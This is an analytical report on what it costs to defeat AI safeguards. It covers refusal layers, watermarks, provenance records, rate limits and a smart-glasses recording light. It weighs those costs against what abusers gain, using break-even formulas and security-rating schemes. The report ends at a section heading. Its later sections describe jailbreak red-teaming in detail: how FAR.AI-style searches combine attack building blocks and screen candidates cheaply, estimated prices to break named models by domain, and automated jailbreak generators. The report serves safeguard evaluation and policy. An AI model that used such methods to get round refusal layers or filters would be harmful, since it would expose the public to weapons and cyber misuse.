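# Comparing the cost of defeating AI safeguards with what abusers gain

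## Five safeguards and what it means to defeat them

An AI safeguard is a feature that a company builds into an AI product to prevent, limit or reveal its misuse. For instance, chatbots refuse some requests, and some image generators mark their pictures as synthetic. People have found ways past safeguards of every common type, so a company can't credibly promise an unbreakable one. A safeguard can still make misuse expensive, but how expensive it must be to deter abusers depends on what they stand to gain.

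The recording light on Meta's camera glasses is a simple example. A white light on the front blinks when the wearer takes a photo or records a video, so that people nearby know about the recording (Meta, 2026). It has no off switch. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who disables it for about $60. He had a growing list of customers, and the glasses he returned looked new and otherwise worked as before. The light stops a wearer who wants to film strangers secretly only if the footage is worth less to him than $60 and the trouble of getting the work done. That is probably enough to deter someone who is mildly curious, but probably not someone who plans to film every weekend.

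### What the safeguards do

The recording light protects bystanders, who did not buy the glasses or agree to be recorded. It is an unusual feature because the customer pays for a part that restrains him. An abuser has defeated it when the camera records and no light shows.

A watermark is a signal that the developer's system adds to the content itself by slightly altering the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording, so that a detector can later recognise the output as AI-made. The change is usually too small for people to notice. Watermarks help anyone who might mistake a fake for the real thing, and anyone whom a fake depicts. Abusers can defeat a watermark by making the detector miss it in synthetic content, so that a fake passes as genuine. They can also make the detector find a watermark in an authentic photograph, which discredits real evidence.

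Provenance metadata is a record that travels with a file and describes where the file came from and how it has been edited. The camera or software that writes the record signs it cryptographically, so a viewer's software can check whether the record and file still match. The best-known format is C2PA, named after the industry's Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It benefits viewers, as well as honest photographers and newsrooms who want to prove that their material is what they say it is. This safeguard is defeated when a file arrives with no record, or with a false record that passes the check. Watermarks and metadata can also back each other up. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young et al., 2026), a Microsoft report, examined how far such combinations can be trusted. According to The Decoder's summary, a checker can have high confidence only if the signed record is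 valid and matches the content, or if a watermark in the content points to such a record stored elsewhere.

A refusal layer is the training and filters that stop a model from answering harmful requests. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one for an imaginary developer. Training teaches the model to decline, one classifier screens each request before it reaches the model, and another screens each answer before it reaches the user. Most of the people a refusal layer protects are outside the conversation, such as the potential victims of a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

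A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its refusal layer should block, and a universal jailbreak is one that works across most harmful requests in a subject area. Researchers define "universal" differently. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues require answers equal to those of an unrestricted model. Two published prices for a universal jailbreak may therefore be for attacks that meet different standards.

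A rate limit caps how much one customer can get from a system in a given period, such as the number of images per hour. It doesn't prevent individual harmful outputs, but it helps people who are harmed by the volume of abuse, such as the targets of mass-produced scams. It also saves the company money on computing. An abuser defeats it by getting more than the cap allows. How hard that is depends largely on how well the company knows who its customers are. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues similarly checks identities to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts.

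Refusal layers and rate limits block an act or limit its scale, while recording lights, watermarks and provenance metadata only reveal it. These signals protect people only if someone notices them, understands them and can act on them, so they can fail without any effort by the abuser. Critics of Meta's recording light object that some people do not know what the blinking means and that others cannot see it well in the daytime (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). A wearer who films those people does not need the $60 modification.

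A company can turn a revealing safeguard into a blocking one. From the second generation on, Meta's glasses shut off the camera when something covers the recording light, and in July 2026 Meta announced that the camera would also shut off when someone had tampered with or destroyed the light. To record secretly, the wearer then has to defeat both the light and the shut-off.

Guidance on testing AI models mostly covers safeguards that block misuse. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, sorts safeguards into three types. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a model, access safeguards stop them from reaching the model at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. A light or a watermark doesn't clearly fit any of these types.

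### What defeating a safeguard costs

Circumvention cost is everything an abuser must put in to defeat a safeguard, including money, time, skill and equipment, plus the risk of punishment. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a rulebook from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sets out how to score most of these for attacks on smartcards, the chips in bank cards and similar devices. Evaluators give each attack points for elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to the target and equipment, with more points meaning a harder attack.

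The smartcard rules score an attack in two phases. "Identification" covers devising the attack and showing that it succeeds. "Exploitation" covers a different person repeating it on another card with the instructions in hand. The general method from which the rules derive has no such split. The smartcard industry wanted one because its customers need to know what an attack will cost once somebody has published a script for it online.

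For an AI safeguard, the same split gives a one-off cost of first finding a way past it and a per-use cost of each later use. ENISA weights time more heavily in the later phase, so a job that takes more than an hour but less than a day earns one point during identification and three during exploitation. That seems right, since one person bears the one-off cost and everybody who follows bears the per-use cost. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, evaluators award no points for exploitation. A universal jailbreak is close to such a key, because it may be hard to find but anyone with a copy can use it for one question after another.

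The hobbyist who disables recording lights did the one-off work of learning how. His customers pay him $60 instead of learning it themselves, and once the light is disabled, they can record more secret videos at no extra cost. The smartcard rules assume, as a worst case, that the first attacker shares everything with later ones. ENISA concedes that this will not always hold, particularly between rival criminal organisations. If the first attacker sells instead of sharing, a later attacker's cost includes whatever the seller can charge.

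A one-off cost can also recur when a developer updates its safeguards. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, contrast smartcards, which makers often cannot update easily, with connected devices, which often get regular patches. AI services are like the connected devices. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, so an abuser who found one on Monday may have to start looking again on Tuesday. An update also raised the cost of defeating the light on Meta's smart glasses for people who had already tampered with it. Capelouto (2026), in *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*, reported that the update had switched off photo and video on those devices, leaving the owners with "a pair of expensive Bluetooth headphones."

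The risk of punishment is the hardest part to estimate, and the smartcard factors omit it. The punishment also need not fall directly on the abuser. Meta removes advertisements for tampering services, may ban the accounts behind them, and takes legal action against sellers. These measures target sellers, so a wearer would mainly face a higher price or a longer search for the service.

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring punishment in time. They use a red team, a group of people paid or invited to attack a system so that its developer can measure and fix its weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells red-team members when it would have banned them, without actually banning them, and adds to their recorded hours the time a separate team needed to get round the identity checks. This works for a lost account but would work much less well for the risk of prison, and the same developer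 also reports the worst cases to the police.

### What the abuser gains and what the victim loses

People often speak of the "payoff" of misuse, which can mean either the abuser's gain or the harm. The abuser's gain is what he gets out of the misuse beyond what the next best method would have given him. The harm is the loss to victims and to society.

An abuser gains only what defeating the safeguard adds to his next best means. Meta points out that phones and action cameras have no recording light of this kind. A man who wants footage of strangers can already get some with a phone, so the main thing he gains from modified glasses is that nobody sees him hold up a camera. The same is true of chatbots. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak in each of four models. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked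 in every domain tested cost $58. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the likely cost above $14,000. If the weaker model can do what the attacker needs, he gains little by jailbreaking a stronger one, however well or badly the stronger one is defended.

The harm an abuser causes can far exceed what he gains. Clymer and colleagues consider a "novice", a lone person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They suggest measuring that harm in deaths per year or in financial damage. The novice may earn nothing from it. Whatever he gains, his savings and spare time limit what he can put into the attempt, and they bear no relation to the number of people he might hurt.

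A person can also gain from defeating a safeguard without harming anyone. The same imaginary developer pays cash for jailbreaks that people report to it, then adds them to its training data, which if anything leaves the public safer.

Comparing an abuser's gain with the cost of defeating a safeguard helps predict whether he will try, but how much it matters if he succeeds depends on the harm he can do. A safeguard that costs more to defeat than nearly all abusers would gain may be adequate for spam, where the few who persist do limited damage, but inadequate for a weapon, where even one person who persists is too many.

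### From "can it be broken?" to a safety case

Testers for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found universal jailbreaks that defeated the refusal layers of every AI system they examined. Since every system failed, they can only be told apart by how much effort it takes to break them. The institute compared how two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025 handled requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to defeat the second, which required a new attack. In 2026 the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). These times measure the one-off effort by experts. The institute expects that a novice would need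 far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

Still, whether seven hours is a lot depends on what the attacker gains. ENISA illustrates this with two systems similar to bank cards. In the first, each card holds only its own keys, and the operator deactivates them within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless to a thief. In the second, each card holds keys that work across the whole system, so an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

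A safety case can combine the effort needed to defeat safeguards and the harm that would follow in one argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case can succeed even if someone can break the safeguards. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the top claim is that the expected harm from an AI assistant with safeguards stays below a stated threshold. The number of hours the red team needs to defeat the safeguards supports that claim only when combined with an estimate of how much time would-be abusers are willing to spend.

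Developers have no common standard for judging a safeguard's strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the choice of measure, and the value to require at a given level of risk, as still open. In June 2026, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, by researchers at the AI governance think tank GovAI, similarly found "no agreed way to judge" whether developers' safeguards are effective. It recommended that developers report in a standard form how easily people can bypass them.

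## The economic argument for comparing cost with gain

Designers of vaults and locks compared the cost of getting past a barrier, which they called the work factor, with the resources of a likely thief. By 1975, computer scientists had considered this rule for their own field and thought it applied only partly.

The strength of a password depends on who is attacking it and with what. There are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days without a break to try them all, while a computer making a million guesses a second would need less than half a second.

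An attacker can't defeat most software protections by trying every possibility, so there is no number of possibilities from which to calculate how long an attack will take. To get past a sound access check, for example, he has to find a programming mistake or wait for the hardware to fail, and nobody can predict with much confidence how long either will take. Developers also can't calculate how long it takes to find a jailbreak that gets past a refusal layer, so they have to watch people look for one.

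### Letting a market set the price

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed a measure called the cost to break, which is the lowest expected cost at which anyone can discover and exploit a flaw in a system. He thought a company could learn roughly what that cost was by offering rewards for finding flaws.

Suppose a company offers $10,000 for every new flaw in its own product and fixes each one that people report. Once people stop claiming the reward, the company can argue that breaking the product costs at least $10,000, since anyone who could do it for less would have made a profit by reporting the flaw. Rewards can also set an upper limit on the cost of breaking a rival's product. If the company offers $2,000 for a working flaw in that product and somebody sells it one, a criminal could presumably have bought the same flaw at the same price. A company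 that doesn't know how much to offer can start low and raise the reward over time. People who have already found a flaw can't wait long for a higher reward, because somebody else may report it first.

Both bounds are uncertain. An unclaimed reward may only mean that few people tried. A researcher who would sell a flaw to a company might refuse to sell it to a criminal, in which case the criminal's cost is above the upper bound. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, pointed out that someone who can earn more from a flaw than the reward pays will not report it. He also worried about the expense, since a company that advertises a $20,000 reward has to pay it for every flaw found. A run of repairs can also make the company's product look worse than a rival's that nobody has tested. AI developers that offer bounties for jailbreaks face both problems.

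The price of a flaw is useful for judging a safeguard when compared with what the flaw is worth. Schechter suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from an attacker who wants money. He added in a footnote that this fails if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That exception matters more than the rule for any product with many users, so Ozment compared the unclaimed reward with the total worth of everything the product protects, across all customers and installations. He conceded that for a widely used product this total would almost certainly exceed any reward on offer.

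Ozment had two answers to that. First, a thief who gets access to a lot of information will find it hard to turn into money, so the legal reward may be his best offer. Second, even if the price can't show that a product is strong enough, it can show that one product is stronger than another. The second answer seems sounder, but it only supports comparisons between products.

### Building the break-even condition

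Schechter and Smith took up the footnote in 2003, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* They considered a thief looking for an unreported flaw in a program that many organisations use. He decides whether the search is worthwhile by adding up what he could take from all of them, so an organisation isn't safe just because breaking in would cost more than he could take from it alone. They thought that comparing the cost with the gain from one target still worked for a dishonest employee, who typically commits a single crime against a single target.

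Their model builds on a 1968 model by the economist Gary Becker, in which an offender weighs the benefit of a crime against the likelihood and severity of punishment. The same reasoning applies to someone who wants to misuse an AI product and needs a bypass, meaning any way past its safeguard.

An attempt to defeat a safeguard succeeds with probability *p*, and success is worth *G* to the abuser beyond what his next best means would give him. He spends *c* in money and time on the attempt. He also has a probability *q* of being caught and losing *L*, which might be an account, a fine or his freedom. His average net gain per attempt is therefore *pG* − *c* − *qL*.

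Somebody also has to find the bypass in the first place, at a one-off cost of *F*. If the bypass works for *n* uses, each use has to recover *F*/*n* of that cost:

**net gain per use = *pG* − *F*/*n* − *c* − *qL***

If the result is positive, misuse pays. If it is negative, a person who weighs costs will leave the product alone.

The profit from a bypass depends heavily on *n*, the number of times it is used. In an invented example, a successful misuse is worth $5,000 and half of all attempts succeed, so an attempt brings in $2,500 on average. Finding the bypass costs $14,000, and each use costs another $100. Each use also carries a 5 percent chance of getting caught and losing $10,000, which is an average loss of $500. An abuser who uses the bypass once loses $12,100 on average. If he and others use it 100 times in total, they earn an average of $1,760 per use.

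| Uses of the bypass | Net gain per use | Net gain in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$12,100 | −$12,100 |
| 7 | −$100 | −$700 |
| 8 | $150 | $1,200 |
| 20 | $1,200 | $24,000 |
| 100 | $1,760 | $176,000 |

The bypass becomes profitable at the eighth use. Over 100 uses, making it harder to find has little effect on profit. Doubling the one-off cost to $28,000 reduces the profit per use by only $140, and the developer would have to raise the cost above $190,000 to make the 100 uses unprofitable. Doubling the chance of getting caught reduces the profit per use by $500, and halving the chance of success reduces it by $1,250.

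### How long a bypass lasts

In the example *n* is simply a given number, but a developer can influence it. Schechter and Smith assumed that each use of a flaw carries some chance of exposing it, after which the maker repairs it and the thief has to stop. Call that chance *d*. The bypass then lasts 1/*d* uses on average, and its total value to the abuser, before he subtracts the cost of finding it, is

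**(*pG* − *c* − *qL*) / *d***

With the invented numbers, the numerator is $1,900. If *d* is 1 percent, the bypass is worth $190,000. If *d* is above about 14 percent, the bypass is worth less than the $14,000 it costs to find. Doubling *d* always halves the value. Schechter and Smith drew attention to this relationship because it holds even if the defenders can't block an unfamiliar attack and never convict anyone.

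They also assumed that a convicted thief's methods are discovered, so *d* is at least the chance of conviction. If getting caught in the example means conviction, a bypass with a 5 percent chance of conviction per use would last at most 20 uses on average, and the last row of the table would be optimistic.

All this depends on the developer noticing the misuse. Somebody who forces open a flimsy filing cabinet leaves damage that its owner sees the next morning, but misuse of software often leaves no visible trace. So *d* depends on how closely the developer monitors its product and how quickly it can repair it. The developer of an online chatbot could detect misuse and fix the problem within days. For a camera that never connects to the internet, *d* may be close to zero.

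An abuser who expects a bypass to be repaired quickly may try to use it as widely as possible first. Schechter and Smith called this parallel theft. Automation lets a thief hit many targets at once, but many break-ins are easier to spot than a few, and they assumed that he can lose the takings from every target if he is discovered at any one. Suppose all targets are worth the same and each adds one percentage point to the risk of losing everything. His expected takings then peak at 50 targets, where he has a 50% chance of getting nothing. If each target adds only a tenth of a point, they peak at 500 targets.

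Defenders therefore want each additional target to add to a thief's risk. Identical defences prevent this, because a thief who has got past one faces hardly any extra risk at the next. Chatbots are an extreme case, since a developer typically gives a very large number of customers the same model and filters. Schechter and Smith recommended that defences vary more and that victims share information, so that each attack would leave the remaining targets better prepared.

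A more recent model restates the condition in terms of how often a defence must succeed. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) models contests between AI-assisted attackers and defenders. An attack on a defended target becomes unprofitable once the chance of a successful defence exceeds 1 − (cost of attacking / benefit of success). In the invented example with 100 uses, an attempt costs $740, including the expected punishment and a hundredth of the search cost, and a success is worth $5,000. The safeguard would have to stop more than 85 percent of attempts, but it stops only half. This version may be more convenient for developers, who can measure how often their own safeguards work but can only guess at an abuser's costs and gains.

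### Objections to the argument

#### Anyone can copy a bypass

Once someone publishes a bypass, nobody else has to pay the one-off cost of finding it, and in the example each later user earns $1,900 per use. A published figure for this one-off cost may therefore apply to only one person.

RAND (2024), a research organisation, gave a similar warning in a report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that contain an AI model's abilities. An analyst might estimate that a way into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has such tools pays far less to use one again. Small attackers can also benefit from others' work. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that can give its user full remote control of a device.

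But copying removes only one of the abuser's costs. He still pays for each use, sometimes fails and risks getting caught. If his remaining expected costs exceed his expected gain, abuse is unprofitable even when the bypass is free. In the example, the developer could achieve this by raising the cost of each use from $100 to more than $2,000, raising the chance of getting caught from 5 percent to more than 24 percent, or cutting the success rate from 50 percent to less than 12 percent. These are large changes, but a combination of smaller ones would also be enough.

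Wide sharing also tends to shorten a bypass's life, because the more people use it, the sooner the developer is likely to see it. A reward for reporting flaws makes discovery more likely still, since anyone who buys or sells a flaw on the black market can make more money by also reporting it to the company. For this reason, Ozment expected most flaws on general sale to reach the manufacturer eventually. But both points assume that the maker can still repair the product. If it can't, the objection largely stands, and only the per-use costs provide lasting protection.

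#### Abusers move to the weakest product

A developer that strengthens its safeguards may simply send abusers elsewhere. Schechter and Smith expected organisations to want this. In their model, a potential victim tries to make theft unprofitable, but it also tries to be the last target a thief would choose, since something may stop the thief before he reaches it. Being last makes that organisation safer, but not the ones the thief would choose first.

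Suppose a rival product in the example offers the same $5,000 on the same terms, except that a bypass costs $1,000 to find. The abuser makes $900 on his first use and has no reason to try the better-protected product. The developer of the better-protected product could raise the one-off cost from $14,000 to $50,000 without preventing any misuse. It would see few attempts and might conclude that the safeguard was working.

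The formula already allows for this, because *G* is zero when a less protected product serves the abuser just as well. Even a safeguard that costs little to defeat is then enough to send the abuser to that product, and raising the cost doesn't benefit society until somebody strengthens the other product's safeguards. When the better-protected product is much more capable, *G* is large, and driving abusers away from it reduces harm because they have to settle for a less useful product. A developer with the most capable model on the market therefore has more reason to invest in safeguards than one whose model has many equals.

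Evidence from ordinary crime doesn't show how large the effect is. Schechter and Smith cited Goldberg and Nold's finding that burglars were less likely to rob households that showed signs they would report a burglary. This suggests that burglars respond to risk, but it doesn't show how many gave up and how many robbed the neighbours instead. Sharing information is one of the few measures that avoids shifting crime to other targets, since a victim that reports how a thief got in makes the next target harder to rob as well. AI developers could do the same by telling each other about new jailbreaks, although a developer that wants its rivals to look weak has a motive not to.

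#### Some abusers do not weigh costs

Schechter and Smith assumed that thieves do not carry out attacks they expect to lose money on. They made an exception for terrorists, who benefit from the damage itself and may believe they have little to lose if caught. Other people break safeguards for reputation or pleasure. Because searching for a weakness is part of the reward for them, a harder safeguard may attract them more. If one of them publishes a method, everyone who does weigh costs can use it.

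Even a person who ignores profit is limited by his budget, time and skill, so what a bypass requires should be compared with those. The lone novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has less than $30,000. He could probably afford the $14,000 search in the invented example, but not one that cost $190,000.

Cost still matters for abusers who are determined to do damage, but deterring them is harder. A safeguard deters a swindler if defeating it is a bad investment, but it stops these abusers only if defeating it is beyond their means, and any free copy of a bypass puts that back within reach. The break-even condition is a reasonable guide to fraud and spam, but it gives false comfort about terrorism, since an expected financial loss doesn't predict what a terrorist will do.

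#### A small gain can mean grave harm

The formula contains no term for the victim's loss. Bashir and colleagues include one in their model, where it lowers the defender's payoff, but it drops out of the condition that determines whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose a man would pay up to $200 to humiliate a colleague with a fabricated recording that ends her career. A safeguard that costs $300 to defeat would deter him, but one that costs $100 would not, however much she stands to lose.

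Harm has to come in separately, when a developer decides how much to spend on the safeguard and how many exceptions to tolerate.

Suppose 10,000 people would like to misuse a product, and defeating its safeguard costs more than 99.9 percent of them would gain. The safeguard deters all but ten. If each of those ten does $1,000 of damage, the total is $10,000 and the developer can reasonably move on to other problems. If each does $100 million of damage, the total is $1 billion, even though the safeguard deters just as many people. In that case the developer needs to know about the ten people who would gain the most, and it can't learn about them from an average figure for what abusers gain.

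### Fields that already rate protection by effort

Safe makers offer the clearest precedent for comparing cost with gain. In the United States, a TL-15 rating means that a safe held out for 15 minutes of working time against testers with common hand and power tools, and a TL-30 rating means 30 minutes. European laboratories grade a safe on both the time taken and a score for the tools used. Insurers use the grade to decide how much they will cover. In Britain, they typically cover about £10,000 in cash overnight in a Grade I safe and about £35,000 in a Grade III safe, and ten times as much for jewellery and similar valuables. The higher limits make sense if a burglar can spend all the cash he steals but can sell a stolen necklace for only a fraction of its worth.

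Two features of safes make this direct link between effort and value possible. Cash is worth about the same to the thief as to the owner, so one figure can represent both gain and harm. And a burglar who spends half an hour cutting open one safe has to spend roughly as long on the next. AI safeguards often have neither feature. Schechter and Smith expected insurers to press companies to improve their computer security too, but advised insurers to think carefully before covering parallel theft, where one flaw could lead to many claims at once.

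The smartcard rules described earlier derive from Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It rates the "attack potential" that an attack requires by giving points for the same five factors. An attack gets 0 points for time if it takes a day or less, 4 if it takes up to a month and 19 if it takes more than six months. It gets 0 points for expertise if the attacker needs no special skill and 6 if the attacker must be an expert.

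For example, an attack that requires a month (4 points), an expert (6), restricted information (3), brief access to the product (1) and specialised equipment (4) scores 18 points, which is in the "Moderate" band. The bands are "Basic" (up to 9 points), "Enhanced-Basic" (10 to 13), "Moderate" (14 to 19), "High" (20 to 24) and "Beyond High" (25 or more). A product that claims the top level of resistance fails if evaluators find a successful attack that scores less than 25.

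The Common Criteria scale is too coarse for most of today's refusal layers. If the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute and seven-hour attacks both required only public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access, each would score 6 points and count as Basic. An AI version of the scale would need much finer steps at the bottom. Common Criteria allows adjustments to suit a technology and describes its point values as "not mathematically proven".

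The link to value is looser than it is for safes. The drafters recognised that a valuable asset is more likely to motivate an attack, and that a motivated attacker will probably find more expertise and equipment, but they considered value too subjective to convert into points. The developer is supposed to consider value when choosing which level of resistance to aim for. Evaluators then check only whether the product reaches that level, so a product can pass even if the developer underestimated what an attacker would gain.

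RAND's 2024 report set out five categories of attacker and defined the security level needed to withstand each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, used the same categories for the methods and know-how behind AI models.

| Category of attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
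| Professional opportunist | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state-backed group | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders usually have far less money than the syndicates in their category, but they make up for it with access. Attackers in the upper categories also already own tools and infrastructure, so they can do more than their budgets alone would allow.

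These categories suit abusers who do not weigh costs, because they describe the resources an attacker has, not whether the attack is worthwhile. RAND did ask experts to consider whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk when estimating how feasible each kind of attack was, but only on the assumption that he was trying to steal the weights. Neither report derives the required level of security from the value of what is being protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left each organisation to make that judgment through its own cost-benefit analysis.

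An organisation could start that analysis with the figures RAND collected. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. If the finished weights had been worth that much to a thief, an operation costing $10 million, the top of its category, would have needed only about a 13 percent chance of success to break even, ignoring any punishment.

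## Timed and priced tests of AI refusals

The one-off cost of finding a way past a refusal layer is the easiest term in the break-even condition to measure. The UK AI Security Institute counts the hours experts spend looking for a jailbreak, FAR.AI counts the dollars spent, and developers offer prizes for jailbreaks and see whether anyone claims them. Because these methods measure different things, they can give very different impressions of the same model.

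### Hours of expert work

The 10-minute and seven-hour attacks that the UK AI Security Institute reported each had to work across a range of harmful requests and draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented the difference in time as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That interpretation is generous because the comparison covers only two systems, and both attacks concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily.

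Elsewhere the institute found much less progress. Some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. The time needed can vary just as widely within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies said that jailbreaking one model took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones, so the five-hour figure doesn't indicate how well the model resists requests for help with fraud.

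More capable models are not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science test with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. The scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. It concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

In 2026, the institute defeated GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards in about six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model works through many steps on its own. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security vendor, reported that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing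 before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The earlier attacks concerned biology and the later ones hacking, so these results do not show a trend. But they give no sign that defeating the safeguards of the best-defended systems now takes weeks instead of hours.

At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert time costs only $1,400. But few people have the skill, and most of those who do have well-paid legitimate work, so a criminal might have to pay far more or spend months learning. Automation could make this shortage of experts less of an obstacle. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an automated attack, introduced by the institute in February 2026, that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody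 has built such a tool, searching for another jailbreak takes mostly computing time.

### How FAR.AI arrives at a price

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, estimated the monetary cost of such a search. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

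In July 2026 they ran these candidates against Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A candidate counted as universal if it met FAR.AI's three-quarters standard on the 72 requests in at least one domain. Of the 1,000 random candidates, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the random candidates, and none of the 500 assembled by hand, were universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

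The widely quoted prices of about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are averages, calculated by dividing what the researchers spent on testing each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. FAR.AI's launch announcement described the $58 attack as working in every domain, but the technical report does not support that, since neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

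An average also answers the wrong question for most attackers, who need only one jailbreak and can stop when they have it. And 63 jailbreaks might be minor variations on a handful of ideas, in which case they are harder to hit upon than 63 unrelated ones. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first universal jailbreak. Roughly, they multiplied three quantities:

**cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate**

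The price per attempt is what the provider charges for one request and its reply. The number of candidates tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one candidate in 50 works, an attacker who picks at random can expect to try about 50. The researchers raise this estimate when the working jailbreaks closely resemble each other.

An attacker who wants a reliable jailbreak has to test each candidate repeatedly, because a single success may be luck. Timm and colleagues calculated that it takes 103 requests to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a candidate that works 85 percent of the time from one that works 75 percent of the time. A sensible attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and continues only if at least half succeed.

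Suppose, as an invented example, that each request costs 10 cents, one candidate in 50 is universal, and one in ten passes the short test and gets the other 95 requests. The attacker then sends an average of 17.5 requests per candidate, or 875 requests ($87.50) for 50 candidates. Sending all 103 requests for every candidate would take 5,150 requests and cost $515.

### The price depends on the assumed attacker

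Timm and colleagues calculated costs for both kinds of attacker. For chemical requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a universal jailbreak costs $307 with the short test and about $3,300 without it.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, short test first | Grok 4.5, full test only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, short test first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
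| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

One experiment produced at least three figures for the cost of defeating Grok's cyber safeguards. The table lists $206 and $954, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24, apparently the simple average for that domain.

The attacker's skill changes the result even more than saving money does. Of the 500 candidates that the red-teamer assembled, 385 were universal for Grok in at least one domain and 231 for Gemini. Someone picking from that set would need about 1.3 tries on average for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini, compared with about 16 and 56 from the random set.

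For a beginner, though, the figures are probably too low. They cover the provider's charges for sending requests but not the attacker's time, the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, or any accounts the attacker might lose. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without their tools, the prices show only relative difficulty. When they varied their assumptions one at a time, the ranking stayed the same: Grok was the cheapest to break, Gemini came next, and the other two withstood the attacks. The ranking is therefore much more trustworthy than any dollar amount.

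Compared with human labels, the automated grader missed about 24 percent of real successes and wrongly counted about 2 percent of failures as successes, so the true number of working jailbreaks may be higher. The grader did not check the answers' accuracy, which affects what an abuser gains from them.

Filters outside the model probably explain part of the pattern in the table. When the researchers sent Gemini harmful requests without any jailbreak, the service blocked at least 97 percent of the biological requests and none of the cyber requests before the model could reply. A strong result is also possible with little of this filtering. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked fewer than 3 percent of the chemical requests at that stage, and the researchers still found no universal jailbreak.

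Good filters can also hide a model's own failure to refuse harmful requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's latest flagship model that rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening with its filters off, but refused them all with the full production safeguards on. Testing only with the safeguards on would have missed the problem, and anyone who got past the filters would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test even without the filters.

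### Why the best models get only a lower bound

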